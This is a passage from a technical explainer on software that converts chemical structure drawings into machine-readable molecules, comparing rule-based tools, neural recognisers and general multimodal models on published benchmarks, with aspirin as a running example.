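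OSRA sends shapes small enough to be letters to two text-recognition programs, GOCR and OCRAD. In a drawing of aspirin, these should find O three times and OH once. Each label replaces the carbon that OSRA would otherwise place at that end of the bond. One file lists common misreadings of labels, and another translates abbreviations into SMILES. If the chemist had written OAc, OSRA would use the second file to add the acetyl group.

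Other rules cover features that this drawing lacks, such as a circle inside a ring. OSRA reads a line that steadily thickens as a solid wedge and a row of short dashes as a hatched one. Where two lines cross, it has to determine whether they meet at a carbon or one bond passes behind the other. Filippov's manual, *OSRA*, lists isotopes and some element symbols as unrecognised, so the program could not correctly read a drawing of radioactively labelled aspirin.

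Finally, a chemistry library called Open Babel assembles the atoms and bonds into a molecular graph and writes the SMILES. OSRA goes through the whole procedure at three resolutions (72, 150 and 300 dots per inch), which gives up to three candidate molecules, and it keeps the one with the highest confidence score. Filippov and Nicklaus fitted the scoring formula to examples by linear regression. These are the terms that matter for aspirin, in the version of OSRA that entered a 2011 contest called TREC-CHEM:

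$$0.316 - 0.0163\,N_\text{C} + 0.0668\,N_\text{O} - 0.2127\,N_\text{rings} + 0.0713\,N_\text{aromatic} + 0.3429\,N_\text{six-rings} - 0.0378\,N_\text{pieces}$$

Each N is a count. Aspirin is one connected piece with nine carbons, four oxygens and one ring that is both aromatic and six-membered, so its score is 0.60.

### How one small error changes the molecule

The table applies the same formula to three misreadings of the aspirin drawing.

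| What goes wrong | Resulting SMILES | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | 0.60 |
| A gap in the line between the ring and its oxygen | `Cc1ccccc1C(=O)O.COC(C)=O` | 0.53 |
| The oxygen next to the ring read as C | `CC(=O)Cc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | 0.52 |
| A blot at the free line end read as O | `OC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O` | 0.68 |

If a bond line has a gap too wide for the program to bridge, the program reads it as two shorter bonds and puts a carbon at the free end of each. A gap in the bond between aspirin's ring and its ester oxygen, for example, turns the drawing into 2-methylbenzoic acid and methyl acetate. Both are real substances with the right number of bonds on every atom, so a check for chemically impossible structures would not catch the mistake.

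In the third row, the program misread one round letter as another. The molecule in the output lacks aspirin's ester link, so it would not break down in damp air as aspirin does.

If the gap or the misread letter appears at only one of the three resolutions, the correct reading gets a higher score, as it should. With the blot, the wrong molecule scores 0.68 and aspirin only 0.60, because oxygen raises the score. The formula is applied to the finished molecule alone, with no comparison to the drawing. OSRA 2.0.0 later replaced the formula, according to OSRA's *News* page.

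Letters made of straight strokes cause another kind of error. Early versions of OSRA mistook the I of iodine for a single bond, and the program could not read iodine until version 2.0.0. The lowercase l in Cl (chlorine) is about as easy to mistake for a bond.

### Imago, MolVec and a newer program

In *Imago*, Smolov, Zentsev and Rybalkin describe a similar open-source program from 2011 that uses no outside code, so it can run even on mobile devices. Imago sorts shapes into letters and bonds early on, mainly by estimating the height of a capital letter. It also thins solid wedges into plain lines, then checks the original image to see which lines were wedges.

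OSRA's developers report that its early sorting fails on low-resolution images, where the letters touch the bonds. They also report that if a drawing has few letters, the program can misjudge the typical bond length and read atom labels as a chain of bonds. Aspirin's drawing has only five letters, so it could be misread this way.

A team at the US National Institutes of Health wrote MolVec, which is also open source and accepts only images of a single structure. When Rajan and colleagues reviewed it in 2020, its developers had not yet published a paper on it, but they described the same basic sequence of thinning, finding corners and lines, and assembling them by rules.

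Researchers still develop new rule-based programs. In *GraphReco*, Wang, Yu and Liu (2026) address how to merge bond ends, a step where a small deviation in one line can break the whole structure. Their program draws a circle around each end, with a radius of up to a quarter of the typical bond length. If two circles overlap, it assigns a likelihood that the ends are the same atom, from 0.9 for ends that nearly touch to 0.1 for distant ones. It then looks for the most probable combination of decisions across the whole molecule. Wang and colleagues report better accuracy than the leading programs on several large image sets.

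### Scores on clean patent drawings

The early tests were small, and the testers' own program tended to do better. OSRA's developers, Filippov and Nicklaus, compared it with CLiDE on 42 structures, of which OSRA got 26 exactly right and CLiDE 11. In *Automated extraction of chemical structure information from digital raster images*, Park, Rosania and colleagues (2009), who developed ChemReader, found that it did better than OSRA on all three of their sets. On the largest, with 212 drawings, ChemReader got 30% right and OSRA 17%.

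Rajan and colleagues had no program of their own in the comparison when they ran the three open-source tools on four public sets in 2020. They scored the tools by exact match, using InChI:

| Test set | Drawings | OSRA 2.1 | MolVec 0.9.7 | Imago 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO (US patents) | 5,719 | 87.7% | 88.4% | 87.2% |
| UOB (University of Birmingham) | 5,740 | 86.5% | 88.4% | 63.5% |
| CLEF 2012 | 961 | 94.9% | 81.0% | 65.5% |
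| JPO (Japanese patents) | 450 | 57.8% | 66.7% | 40.0% |

The CLEF drawings are clean and neatly separated from their surroundings. Many of the Japanese ones are noisy, with uneven lines and sometimes Japanese characters in the labels, and all three programs did much worse on them.

Later retests give similar results for the US patents but differ elsewhere. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MolParser*, reran the same version of MolVec and got 79.7% on the Birmingham set, almost nine points lower than Rajan and colleagues. OSRA's home page gives 77% on that set for version 2.1.6, lower than the 86.5% the review measured with an older version. The pages don't explain these differences, which could come from how each tester prepared the images or compared the answers, so a gap of a few points between different testers' scores means little.

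According to its home page, OSRA also improved between versions 2.1.6 and 2.2.4, from 87% to 92% on the US patents and from 50% to 62% on the Japanese ones. Some of this gain may be specific to the tests. The development log shows that OSRA's developer added abbreviations from the US, Japanese and Birmingham sets just before version 2.2.4. This is a sensible way to improve a dictionary, but it makes those sets a poor guide to how the program handles new drawings.

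### Scores on varied drawings

Fang and colleagues also tested the programs on harder drawings. Their WildMol-10k set contains 10,000 drawings of ordinary molecules cropped from patents and papers. The crops can be blurred or include bits of neighbouring text, and the drawing styles vary widely. Another set has drawings on coloured backgrounds.

| Test set | OSRA | MolVec | Imago |
|---|---|---|---|
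| US patents (USPTO) | 89.3% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| WildMol-10k | 26.3% | 26.4% | 6.9% |
| Coloured backgrounds | 5.5% | 8.0% | 2.0% |

OSRA's score may have fallen sharply on the last set partly because its conversion to grey turns any strongly coloured background dark. The WildMol scores are more relevant to a training corpus, which would contain all these styles and defects. Fang and colleagues built this test alongside their own neural recogniser, which they trained on similar crops and which scored 76.9%. This may exaggerate its lead, but it does not explain why the rule-based programs lost more than 60 points between one set and the other.

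Krasnov, Barnabas and colleagues also found the existing tools unsatisfactory overall in an independent study, *Comparing software tools for optical chemical structure recognition* (2024). They picked 2,702 images from patents by hand, ran eight programs on them, including OSRA and MolVec, and counted an answer as correct only if every atom and connection was right. To combine the programs' strengths, they trained a classifier that sorts images into four categories and sends each category to the program that handles it best. In a later summary, *Towards More Accurate Chemical Image Recognition*, Krasnov reports that the neural recogniser MolScribe did better than OSRA on single structures, particularly small organic molecules.

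### Why people still use them

Cost is one reason. The source code of OSRA, Imago and MolVec is free, although OSRA's developer sells ready-to-install versions. None of the three has to be trained on labelled drawings, which are expensive to make. Fang and colleagues found that an expert takes over three minutes to write out the notation for a single drawing from scratch.

Rule-based programs also run on ordinary processors. On one workstation, MolVec read the 5,719 US patent drawings in under 29 minutes, or about 200 a minute, while OSRA took almost two and a half hours. At that rate, MolVec would read ten million drawings in about five weeks. Rule-based programs no longer have an advantage in speed, however, since Fang and colleagues report that their neural program reads up to 40 drawings a second.

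The more lasting advantage is that a user can find out why a rule-based program went wrong. OSRA's *Usage* guide lists options to print the average bond length, each spelling correction, and every candidate molecule with its confidence. If OSRA keeps misreading a journal's abbreviation for phenyl, the user can add the misreading to the spelling file so that the program corrects it. Such a change may also introduce errors, since a rule that turns every Pb into Ph would remove real lead atoms. *SwinOCSR* (2022), a paper on a neural recogniser, argues that the parts of a rule-based system depend on each other so heavily that further improvement is extremely difficult.

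OSRA's home page recommends that someone who knows chemistry check the output. That is reasonable for a few hundred drawings from a patent, but nobody could check the drawings in a training corpus with millions. Smolov and colleagues suggested in 2011 that programs should report a confidence estimate for each answer, so that people need to check only the doubtful ones. They considered it an open question how to estimate that confidence, and the blot on the aspirin drawing shows how a simple formula can get it wrong.

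## How neural networks such as DECIMER read a structure drawing

Rule-based programs work poorly if a drawing is even slightly crooked. In *DECIMER.ai*, Rajan, Brinkhaus and colleagues (2023) rotated the drawings in the standard set of US patents by up to five degrees and skewed them slightly, as a careless scan might. The share of structures read exactly right fell from 88% to 7% for OSRA and from 88% to 26% for MolVec, both rule-based programs. The team's own neural network, DECIMER, scored 61% with or without these changes.

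DECIMER is a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It has no rules about lines and letters. Instead, its developers gave it drawings with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusted the parameters to bring the outputs closer to those answers. Networks of this kind now have the best scores in structure recognition, but one that reads software-made drawings almost perfectly can still fail on most of the figures in a chemistry journal.

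### DECIMER writes a caption in SMILES

DECIMER converts a structure drawing into a SMILES string, much as other networks caption a photograph. Its encoder passes small filters over an image of 512 by 512 pixels to pick out simple shapes, then combines these over larger areas to produce vectors (lists of numbers) that describe the parts of the image. The decoder is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It uses the vectors to write the SMILES string one token at a time. Each token is an element symbol, a bracket, a bond sign or a digit.

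DECIMER's token list has no lower-case aromatic atoms, so it writes aspirin as `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`. That is 24 tokens, and a marker for the end of the string makes 25. At each step the decoder takes the image vectors and the tokens so far, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of the whole string S for an image I is the product of these:

$$P(S \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, I)$$

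Here s_t is the token at position t and T is the number of tokens. Training reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the network gives the correct next token a low probability:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, I)$$

Suppose the network gives each correct token of aspirin a probability of 0.99. The loss is then about 0.25, and the probability of the complete string is 0.99 to the power of 25, or about 0.78. For a molecule with 152 tokens, the longest that Rajan and colleagues kept in the training data, the probability would be about 0.22. A network can therefore predict nearly every token correctly and still get many large molecules wrong.

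All of DECIMER's training drawings were synthetic. Rajan and colleagues took about 108 million molecules from PubChem and added artificial Markush structures, made by replacing one to three atoms of a known molecule with labels such as R1. A program called RanDepict drew each molecule once cleanly and three times with defects such as noise, rotation or stray arrows. It chose at random among four drawing libraries and varied the fonts, line widths and orientation. This produced more than 450 million drawings and took almost two weeks on a computing cluster.

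The network also learns abbreviations from its training data. RanDepict sometimes draws a phenyl group in full and sometimes writes "Ph", and both drawings are paired with the same SMILES, so DECIMER doesn't need a dictionary like OSRA's.

### Finding the drawings on a page

Most recognisers are built for images that contain only one structure, so another program first has to cut the drawings out of the page. For *DECIMER-Segmentation*, Rajan, Brinkhaus and colleagues (2021) outlined 9,992 drawings by hand on 1,820 pages of a natural-products journal and trained a network to mark the pixels that belong to a structure.

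The marked area often left out part of the molecule, and only 81.6% of the cut-outs were complete. The team therefore added a conventional image-processing step. It thickens the black parts of the page so that letters touch their bonds, then starts from black pixels near the centre of the marked area and spreads to every black pixel connected to them. This raised the share of complete cut-outs to 99.8%, but it also raised the share containing neighbouring objects from 9.4% to 11.2%. In a scheme of aspirin's breakdown, for example, a reaction arrow that starts too close to the ring could end up in the image of aspirin.

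In 75 articles from three journals, the program found 91.3% of the structures, so even a perfect recogniser placed after it would miss about one drawing in eleven. The true share missed may be higher, because the team counted missed drawings only on pages where the program had found at least one. The later DECIMER.ai system adds a classifier that checks whether each cut-out contains a structure before the recogniser reads it.

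At the reported average of 10.9 seconds per page, segmenting a million pages would take the same machine about four months.

### MolScribe predicts atoms, then bonds

*MolScribe* (Qian, Guo and colleagues, 2023) identifies a weakness in writing SMILES directly. L-alanine can be written as `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` or `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O`. The mark changes from `@@` to `@` because the second string lists the central carbon's neighbours in a different order. No shape in the drawing corresponds to either mark. A captioning network has to work out the geometry and the atom order of its own string at the same time, which networks are not good at.

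MolScribe instead predicts a molecular graph G in two stages, first the atoms A and then the bonds B:

$$P(G \mid I) = P(A \mid I)\; P(B \mid A, I)$$

In the first stage, a decoder like DECIMER's writes each atom's label followed by its horizontal and vertical position. The positions are tokens too. MolScribe divides the 384-by-384-pixel image into a grid of 64 columns and 64 rows, so each cell is six pixels across. In a smaller version of the experiment, Qian and colleagues had the network output exact coordinates instead, and its score on drawings from an unfamiliar program fell from 89.7% to 79.5%.

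In the second stage, a small classifier goes through every pair of atoms and predicts the bond between them:

$$P(B \mid A, I) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \prod_{j=1}^{n} P(b_{ij} \mid A, I)$$

The classifier assigns each pair of atoms one of seven labels: single, double, triple, aromatic, solid wedge, hatched wedge or no bond. Aspirin's 13 non-hydrogen atoms form 78 pairs, 13 of which are bonded. The classifier evaluates each pair in both directions and averages the results, treating a solid wedge in one direction as a hatched wedge in the other.

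Ordinary chemistry software then uses the wedges and the atoms' positions to calculate which mirror-image form the drawing shows, and writes the correct mark for the order in which the SMILES string lists the atoms. Abbreviations are also handled separately. MolScribe reads a label such as CO2H character by character, and a separate routine joins the atoms until each has its full number of bonds. This lets it expand combinations that are not in any list.

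To find out how much the design itself helps, Qian and colleagues trained a captioning network with the same encoder on the same data:

| Test set | Captioning network | MolScribe |
|---|---|---|
| US patents | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Catalogue drawings (UOB) | 88.2% | 87.9% |
| Journal figures (ACS) | 59.8% | 71.9% |

The journal set contains 331 drawings from American Chemical Society journals, which the team collected because the older sets had none from articles. These drawings vary more in style and use more abbreviations. The catalogue drawings have no abbreviations or wedges, so MolScribe's extra steps don't help with them.

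The graph design also needs fewer examples. MolScribe was trained on 1.68 million drawings, one million of them synthetic and the rest from US patents. When Rajan and colleagues retrained DECIMER from scratch on that smaller set, MolScribe consistently did better. They concluded that a purely data-driven design has an advantage only when the training set is very large.

### Typical errors and how to catch them

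DECIMER's mistakes are usually small. On the US patents, its outputs had an average Tanimoto similarity of 0.97 to the right answer, although only 61% were exactly right. About 1% were badly wrong, with a similarity of 0.3 or less. A chemist checking the output by hand can change one atom more quickly than redraw the molecule, but in automatic use even small mistakes go uncorrected.

*MarkushGlyph and OCSRGlyph* (Andonian, Rodriques and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of a newer captioning network, OCSRGlyph, which misread 344 of 5,704 patent drawings. The network got the atoms or their connections wrong in 196 cases, got only the three-dimensional arrangement wrong in 136, and produced invalid SMILES in 12. Checking that the SMILES was valid would therefore have caught about 3% of the errors.

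MolScribe fails in different ways. If it misses an atom or mistakes a stray mark for one, the later steps build the error into the molecule. In Japanese patents, it sometimes turned Japanese characters into extra fragments. Qian and colleagues therefore kept only the largest fragment, which would also delete the smaller part of a salt.

MolScribe's errors are easier to find because every atom in its output has a position in the original image. Qian and colleagues asked three students with a chemistry background to convert drawings of about 35 atoms each. The students took 137 seconds on average when starting from the image alone, 39 when correcting a predicted SMILES string, and 20 when correcting a predicted graph. With only three students, the exact times mean little, but the reason for the difference is fairly clear. A SMILES string has no layout, so the drawing software arranges the molecule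 afresh and the student has to match up two different pictures. The graph keeps the original layout, so a wrong atom stands out.

MolScribe also gives a confidence for every atom and bond, and a score for the whole molecule based on the average of their log probabilities. Higher-scoring answers are more often right. A blurred letter can lower these probabilities because they depend on the image, whereas OSRA's formula scores only the finished molecule.

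OCSRGlyph, a captioning network, reads drawings from US patents about as accurately as the best graph-based programs, despite its simpler design. Its accuracy levelled off at about 90% when it was trained on the usual synthetic and patent drawings, and many of the remaining errors involved wedges. Andonian and colleagues then showed it molecules with wedges more often during training, which raised its accuracy to 93.8%.

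### Rewarding the right molecule

The cross-entropy loss scores tokens one by one, although a single wrong token can ruin the result. It also penalises a valid string that differs from the reference only in the order of its atoms. *MolSight* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried to solve both problems with reinforcement learning, in which a network produces complete answers and training makes the better ones more likely.

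MolSight first goes through ordinary training in two stages, on a large, noisy collection and then on cleaner data with bond labels. In the third stage it writes four SMILES strings for each drawing, and a program gives each valid string a reward:

$$R = 0.4\,T + 0.6\,M$$

T is the Tanimoto similarity to the right answer. M is 1 if the InChIKeys match, 0.3 if only the number of atoms is right, and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose the drawing shows L-alanine, and two of the four strings describe L-alanine and the other two describe D-alanine. The L-alanine strings score 1. If the fingerprint ignores three-dimensional arrangement, the D-alanine strings score 0.4T + 0.6M = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58. The average is 0.79, so training makes the L-alanine strings more likely and the D-alanine strings less likely. The order in which a string lists the atoms does not affect its score.

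For this stage the team made Stereo-200K, a set of 200,000 synthetic drawings of molecules whose three-dimensional arrangement matters. On such molecules in the CLEF patent set, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 80.6%, while accuracy on the connections between atoms alone hardly changed.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues compared the network before and after the third stage, so the extra drawings may have helped too. Andonian and colleagues used the same drawings in ordinary training and also got a clear improvement. Tang, Dang and Wang (2026), in *Fine-tuning DeepSeek-OCR-2 for Molecular Structure Recognition*, tried a similar reward on a different network and gave it up because the exact-match rate tended to fall even when the connections improved slightly. There is therefore better evidence for more training on molecules with wedges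 than for reinforcement learning itself.

### Drawings that stand for families

In MolSight's extended notation, the Markush structure based on aspirin from the first section is `[R1]Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O[R2]`. Patents also use two conventions that are harder to write down. A bond that ends in the middle of a ring means the attached group can sit on any of the ring's atoms, and brackets with a letter such as n mean the piece inside them repeats.

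MolParser, the recogniser from Fang and colleagues, was an early attempt to cover both. Its notation adds tags to ordinary SMILES for the variable parts. *MarkushGrapher-2*, by Strohmeyer, Morin and colleagues, reports that this notation can describe a repeating piece only if that piece is a single atom.

Their own program, from 2026, reads the drawing together with any printed text that defines the variable groups. It works as follows:

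1. An encoder borrowed from MolScribe processes the drawing.
2. A small text-recognition model finds the letters and words in the image and records their positions.
3. Another encoder combines the text, the positions and the image.
4. A decoder uses the output of both encoders to write an extended SMILES string and a table of the groups allowed at each position.

On 1,000 drawings from five patent offices, MarkushGrapher-2 got 53.7% right with its text-recognition model and 15.4% without it. It read the fixed skeleton correctly in 73.3% of cases, so the variable parts account for many of the errors. The printed definitions are harder still. On 103 images that include them, the program got 56% of the drawings and 22% of the tables right, and got both right in only 13% of the images.

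Andonian and colleagues later did slightly better with MarkushGlyph, a single network of two billion parameters that reads the text directly from the image. It scored 58.2% on the 878 publicly available drawings from the same patent set. They found that the usual scoring method accepts some wrong answers, such as one that adds a variable group that is not in the drawing. With a stricter method, MarkushGlyph scored 52.1% and MarkushGrapher-2 scored 51.1%, so the two are about equal on that set.

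### Synthetic and real training drawings

Almost every team uses synthetic drawings because software can produce them in any number, with perfect labels. In *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the battery company SES AI measured how well such drawings work as training data. The team fine-tuned 21 recognisers by training existing multimodal models further on structure drawings.

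An early version, trained only on synthetic drawings, got 95% right on clean drawings made by software. On real drawings, it got 15% right for journal figures and about 12% for each of two patent sets. About 72% of its answers for the journal figures were valid molecules, so it had learned to write SMILES but often wrote the wrong molecule. Yang and colleagues also describe a large drop in accuracy from standard tests to images from the chemical literature.

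The main experiment covered 18 of the 21 recognisers. Guan and colleagues took three base models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and GLM-4.1V-9B, and trained each with six different shares of real drawings. The total stayed at about 496,000 drawings and the amount of training was the same, so each real drawing replaced a synthetic one. These are the average scores on four sets of real drawings:

| Share of real drawings | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 | GLM-4.1V |
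|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.9% | 2.7% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| 10% | 56.6% | 55.2% | 58.3% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| 40% | 63.5% | 67.7% | 69.7% |
| 70% | 67.4% | 71.2% | 73.4% |

The first 5%, about 25,000 real drawings, brought roughly two thirds of the total improvement for every base model. Adding them also mattered much more than the choice of model. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21 points with no real drawings to six points with 70%. But scores on clean synthetic drawings fell by 10 to 14 points between the first and last rows.

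Each combination had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring cells could be chance. The jump from 0% to 5% is far too large to be chance.

In a separate series of runs with Qwen2.5-VL, exact match for journals alone rose from 15% with no real drawings in the training set to 37% when real drawings made up about a tenth of it, and to 46% when they made up half. Guan and colleagues treat this series as descriptive because the runs also differed in length and other details.

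### Why more synthetic drawings did not help

The team also tried to improve accuracy by increasing the number of synthetic training molecules from 200,000 to seven million, but accuracy on a test set from the same source stayed between 90% and 91.4%. Using more drawing programs or adding heavier artificial damage to the images did not consistently improve accuracy either. The team tested these changes only on synthetic drawings, so the results do not directly show how they would affect accuracy on journal figures.

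The likely explanation is that another million synthetic drawings mostly repeats what the model learned from the first million. A renderer draws new molecules in familiar styles, while real figures have features that its settings do not cover, such as unusual drawing conventions, compression, tight cropping and notes beside the structure. In the Qwen series, accuracy on journal figures tripled even though the part of the model that processes the image did not change. The model could evidently already detect the relevant shapes in real figures but lacked examples of which structures they represented.

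DeepSeek-OCR, the document parser whose five million chemical training examples were all synthetic, fits this explanation. Strohmeyer and colleagues found that its exact-match rate was 78.7% on the catalogue drawings, 36.9% on US patents and 25.8% on Fang and colleagues' varied crops from patents and papers. Guan and colleagues' synthetic-only model scored 52% on the catalogue set, also much better than on other real drawings. Guan and colleagues don't explain why, and they call the set hand-drawn. Qian and colleagues list it as catalogue images and describe them as relatively simple and close to DECIMER's synthetic training data, which would explain both results.

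Synthetic drawings are still useful for training if they vary in the right way. When Qian and colleagues trained a small MolScribe without varied styles and artificial defects, its score on drawings from an unfamiliar program fell from 89.7% to 72.1%. DECIMER correctly read 27% of a set of hand-drawn structures, and 60% after further training on synthetic drawings that imitated handwriting. In Guan and colleagues' comparison, DECIMER also did much better than their model trained only on synthetic drawings, possibly because RanDepict produced many more drawings in many styles.

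That comparison used the same images and scoring for every program. It includes MolNexTR, a 2024 program that predicts atoms and bonds like MolScribe but has a convolutional encoder, which is meant to capture fine local detail. The last two rows are Guan and colleagues' own models, both based on GLM-4.1V:

| Program | Clean synthetic | Journal figures | US patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECIMER | 95.8% | 29.6% | 58.6% |
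| MolScribe | 71.6% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| MolNexTR | 80.2% | 52.0% | 79.6% |
| OCSRGlyph | 78.4% | 48.6% | 92.8% |
| Balanced model | 96.2% | 48.9% | 75.6% |
| Model with 70% real drawings | 73.4% | 59.8% | 84.8% |

Guan and colleagues present the balanced model as their strongest overall because it also does well on synthetic drawings. The last model is better on real documents, but its lead over MolScribe on journal figures is five drawings out of 331, which is well within chance. OCSRGlyph is clearly ahead on patents but behind on journals, so a high score on patents is weak evidence that a program will handle journal articles well.

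MolScribe scores lower here than in Qian and colleagues' paper, which reports 71.9% on the same journal figures and 92.6% on US patents. Guan and colleagues score more strictly, but this explains only part of the difference. Even when they ignored three-dimensional arrangement, MolScribe got 64.6% on the journal figures.

### What a good recogniser costs to build

Computing power is a minor obstacle to training these networks. Guan and colleagues report training times of 9.5 to 38 hours per run on H200 chips, and roughly 400 hours in total for about 25 runs. Zhang and colleagues trained MolSight on one server with four consumer graphics cards. OCSRGlyph has only 94 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model. The code for most of these programs is public.

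Labelled real drawings are harder to get, and the difficulty depends on the source. The US patent office publishes structure files alongside the images in its patents, and Qian and colleagues used these to assemble 680,000 labelled drawings, though some of the labels are wrong. Journals don't provide comparable files. Fang and colleagues found that an expert starting from scratch took three minutes to label a drawing, so labelling 25,000 would take about 1,250 hours.

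Patent drawings are only a partial substitute for journal figures as training data. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 600,000 synthetic drawings and 200,000 from patents. It reached 61% on US patents but only 30% on journal figures.

Existing recognisers can reduce the work of labelling drawings. Guan and colleagues ran several on the same journal figures and kept an answer as a label only if enough of them agreed. This gave 9,074 labelled drawings, and 6,146 after further filtering. The method favours drawings that the programs can already read, because they agree on those most often. The difficult ones go to a queue for a person to check.

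A small team can therefore use public data and rented hardware to build a program that reads more than 90% of ordinary structure drawings in US patents. For journal figures, the best result under strict scoring is about 60%. Accuracy was still rising at the largest share of real drawings that Guan and colleagues tried, so more labelled journal figures would probably raise accuracy further.

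## How well general multimodal models read structure drawings

DECIMER and MolScribe only convert structure drawings into machine-readable form. A general multimodal model takes an image and a question in the same prompt, so its user needs no chemistry software to ask for a molecule's SMILES string or to ask directly what the molecule does. The general models of 2024 and 2025 read structure drawings much worse than the best specialist recognisers. Newer models appear to do far better, but their tests differ too much from the earlier ones to show how large the improvement is.

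### From image patches to tokens

A language model works with tokens, so a multimodal model first has to convert an image into tokens. Its vision encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each one into a vector. Many models then merge neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence. The language model receives these vision tokens alongside the tokens of the question and writes its answer much as DECIMER's decoder does.

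Suppose a drawing of aspirin fills a 512 × 512 pixel image, and each vision token covers a 32 × 32 square. The image becomes 16 × 16 = 256 tokens, many of which cover only blank paper. The two lines of a double bond may be six pixels apart, so they often fall within the same square, and a single vector has to encode that there are two. If that information is lost for the double bond in the acetyl group, the model may write `CC(O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. This string is valid because the atoms at both ends of the bond each gain an unwritten hydrogen, but it doesn't describe aspirin.

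In *MolSight*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe two further problems. (Their vision-language model shares only its name with the recogniser from Zhang and colleagues.) Vision encoders learn mainly from everyday images, in which colour, texture and layout carry most of the meaning, while a structure drawing consists of thin lines on white. Vision tokens also preserve which squares of the image are side by side, which is different from which atoms share a bond. Aspirin's two side groups, for example, are drawn next to each other, but no bond joins them directly.

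In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark of more than 13,000 questions about images such as handwriting, graphs, circuit diagrams and structure drawings. One wrong stroke or line in these images can change the whole meaning, whereas a caption for a photograph can still be right if the model miscounts the leaves on a tree. In chemistry, many models could name the letters and obvious bonds in a drawing but left out or miscounted the implied carbons and hydrogens. Across subjects, models often failed at basic recognition but still appeared competent on reasoning questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the models compensate for what they fail to recognize with knowledge learned from text.

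Their clearest example comes from handwriting. Models asked to find a wrong stroke in a Chinese character often replaced the character with the nearest correct one. The same error in chemistry would replace an unusual molecule with a familiar one that looks similar. For example, 3-acetoxybenzoic acid has the same two side groups on its ring as aspirin, but one position further apart. A model that mistook it for aspirin could then answer every question about aspirin correctly, giving the reader no reason to suspect a mistake.

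Valid output is poor evidence of correct reading, as with the specialist recognisers. Wang, Pan and colleagues quote earlier results in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a valid SMILES string for 74.5% of a set of drawings but gave the right molecule for 1%.

### Eighteen systems on recent journal figures

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues published scores for 18 systems on MolRecBench-Wild, their set of 5,029 drawings from about 820 papers in seven chemistry journals. The team labelled each drawing for 37 kinds of difficulty. Eighteen are visual, such as blur, coloured backgrounds and stray arrows, and 19 are chemical, such as charges and bonds to metals. About 93% of the drawings have at least one label, and 42% have both visual and chemical labels. The team picked the drawings from a larger pool to cover the whole range of difficulty, so they are probably harder on average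 than the figures in an ordinary journal issue.

Each system wrote SMILES, a molecular graph, or both. The simplified graph in the table records atoms and common bond types:

| System | Type | SMILES | Simplified graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolScribe | Specialist | 41.1% | 34.5% |
| MolNexTR | Specialist | 40.9% | 34.4% |
| GTR-Mol-VLM | Specialist | 40.4% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 30.1% | 15.7% |
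| Mathpix | Document parser | 27.9% | – |
| InternVL3.5 | General | 25.6% | 6.9% |
| DECIMER 2.2 | Specialist | 22.8% | – |
| MolGrapher | Specialist | 20.3% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5 | General | 19.7% | 10.0% |
| Intern-S1 | Tuned for science | 19.0% | 6.6% |
| Seed1.6-Thinking | General | 15.6% | 7.1% |
| Logics-Parsing | Document parser | 15.5% | – |
| GLM-4.5V | General | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| ChemDFM-X | Tuned for chemistry | 9.8% | – |
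| GPT-4o | General | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | General | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| OCSU | Specialist | 6.1% | – |
| ChemVLM | Tuned for chemistry | 4.8% | – |

The general models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores no longer show what such models can do. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11 points below MolScribe but above DECIMER. The specialist tools also did badly. MolScribe read only 41% of these figures correctly, compared with 58% of another set of journal figures in Guan and colleagues' strict comparison.

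The scores for document parsers matter most for training data, because a developer who wants figures transcribed would probably use a parser. Mathpix would add the wrong molecule to the corpus, or no molecule, for about seven in ten drawings like these. In one example, it gave several differently numbered R groups the same label and left out some atoms.

All the general models scored lower on graphs than on SMILES. Gemini's score fell by about half and InternVL's by almost three quarters, while MolScribe lost less than seven points. For a graph, the model has to give each atom a position and list every bond, so it can't just reproduce a familiar string. The gap also partly reflects how the two formats were scored. The graph scoring penalised correct chemistry in the wrong convention, as with Gemini's benzene rings, and the SMILES scores cover only those drawings for which the team could produce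 a SMILES reference.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of the difference between general models to explicit reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, which fits this explanation. But on SMILES, InternVL3.5, which they don't class as a reasoning model, beat four of the five they do class that way. Each model's training data may matter just as much.

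The prompt may also have lowered the general models' scores by a few points. Its only example of a correct answer pairs the name of one compound with the SMILES string of another compound that has an extra methyl group.

### Newer models with code tools

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026, *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?*) tested nine newer models in November 2026 on MolDraft, their benchmark of 300 drawings. The model has to recognize the molecule and also produce a file with the position in space of every atom. For aspirin, this would mean three coordinates for each of 21 atoms.

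Each model worked as an agent, which means that it could call tools, look at the results and try again, up to a limit of 100 model calls per drawing. It had an image viewer, a command line for running code, a viewer for the structure it had built, and a program that adjusts a rough structure to a physically reasonable shape. It had no internet access. A separate program then checked the file in four steps:

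1. It counts the atoms of each element.
2. It calculates from the positions which atoms share a bond, and compares these connections with the reference.
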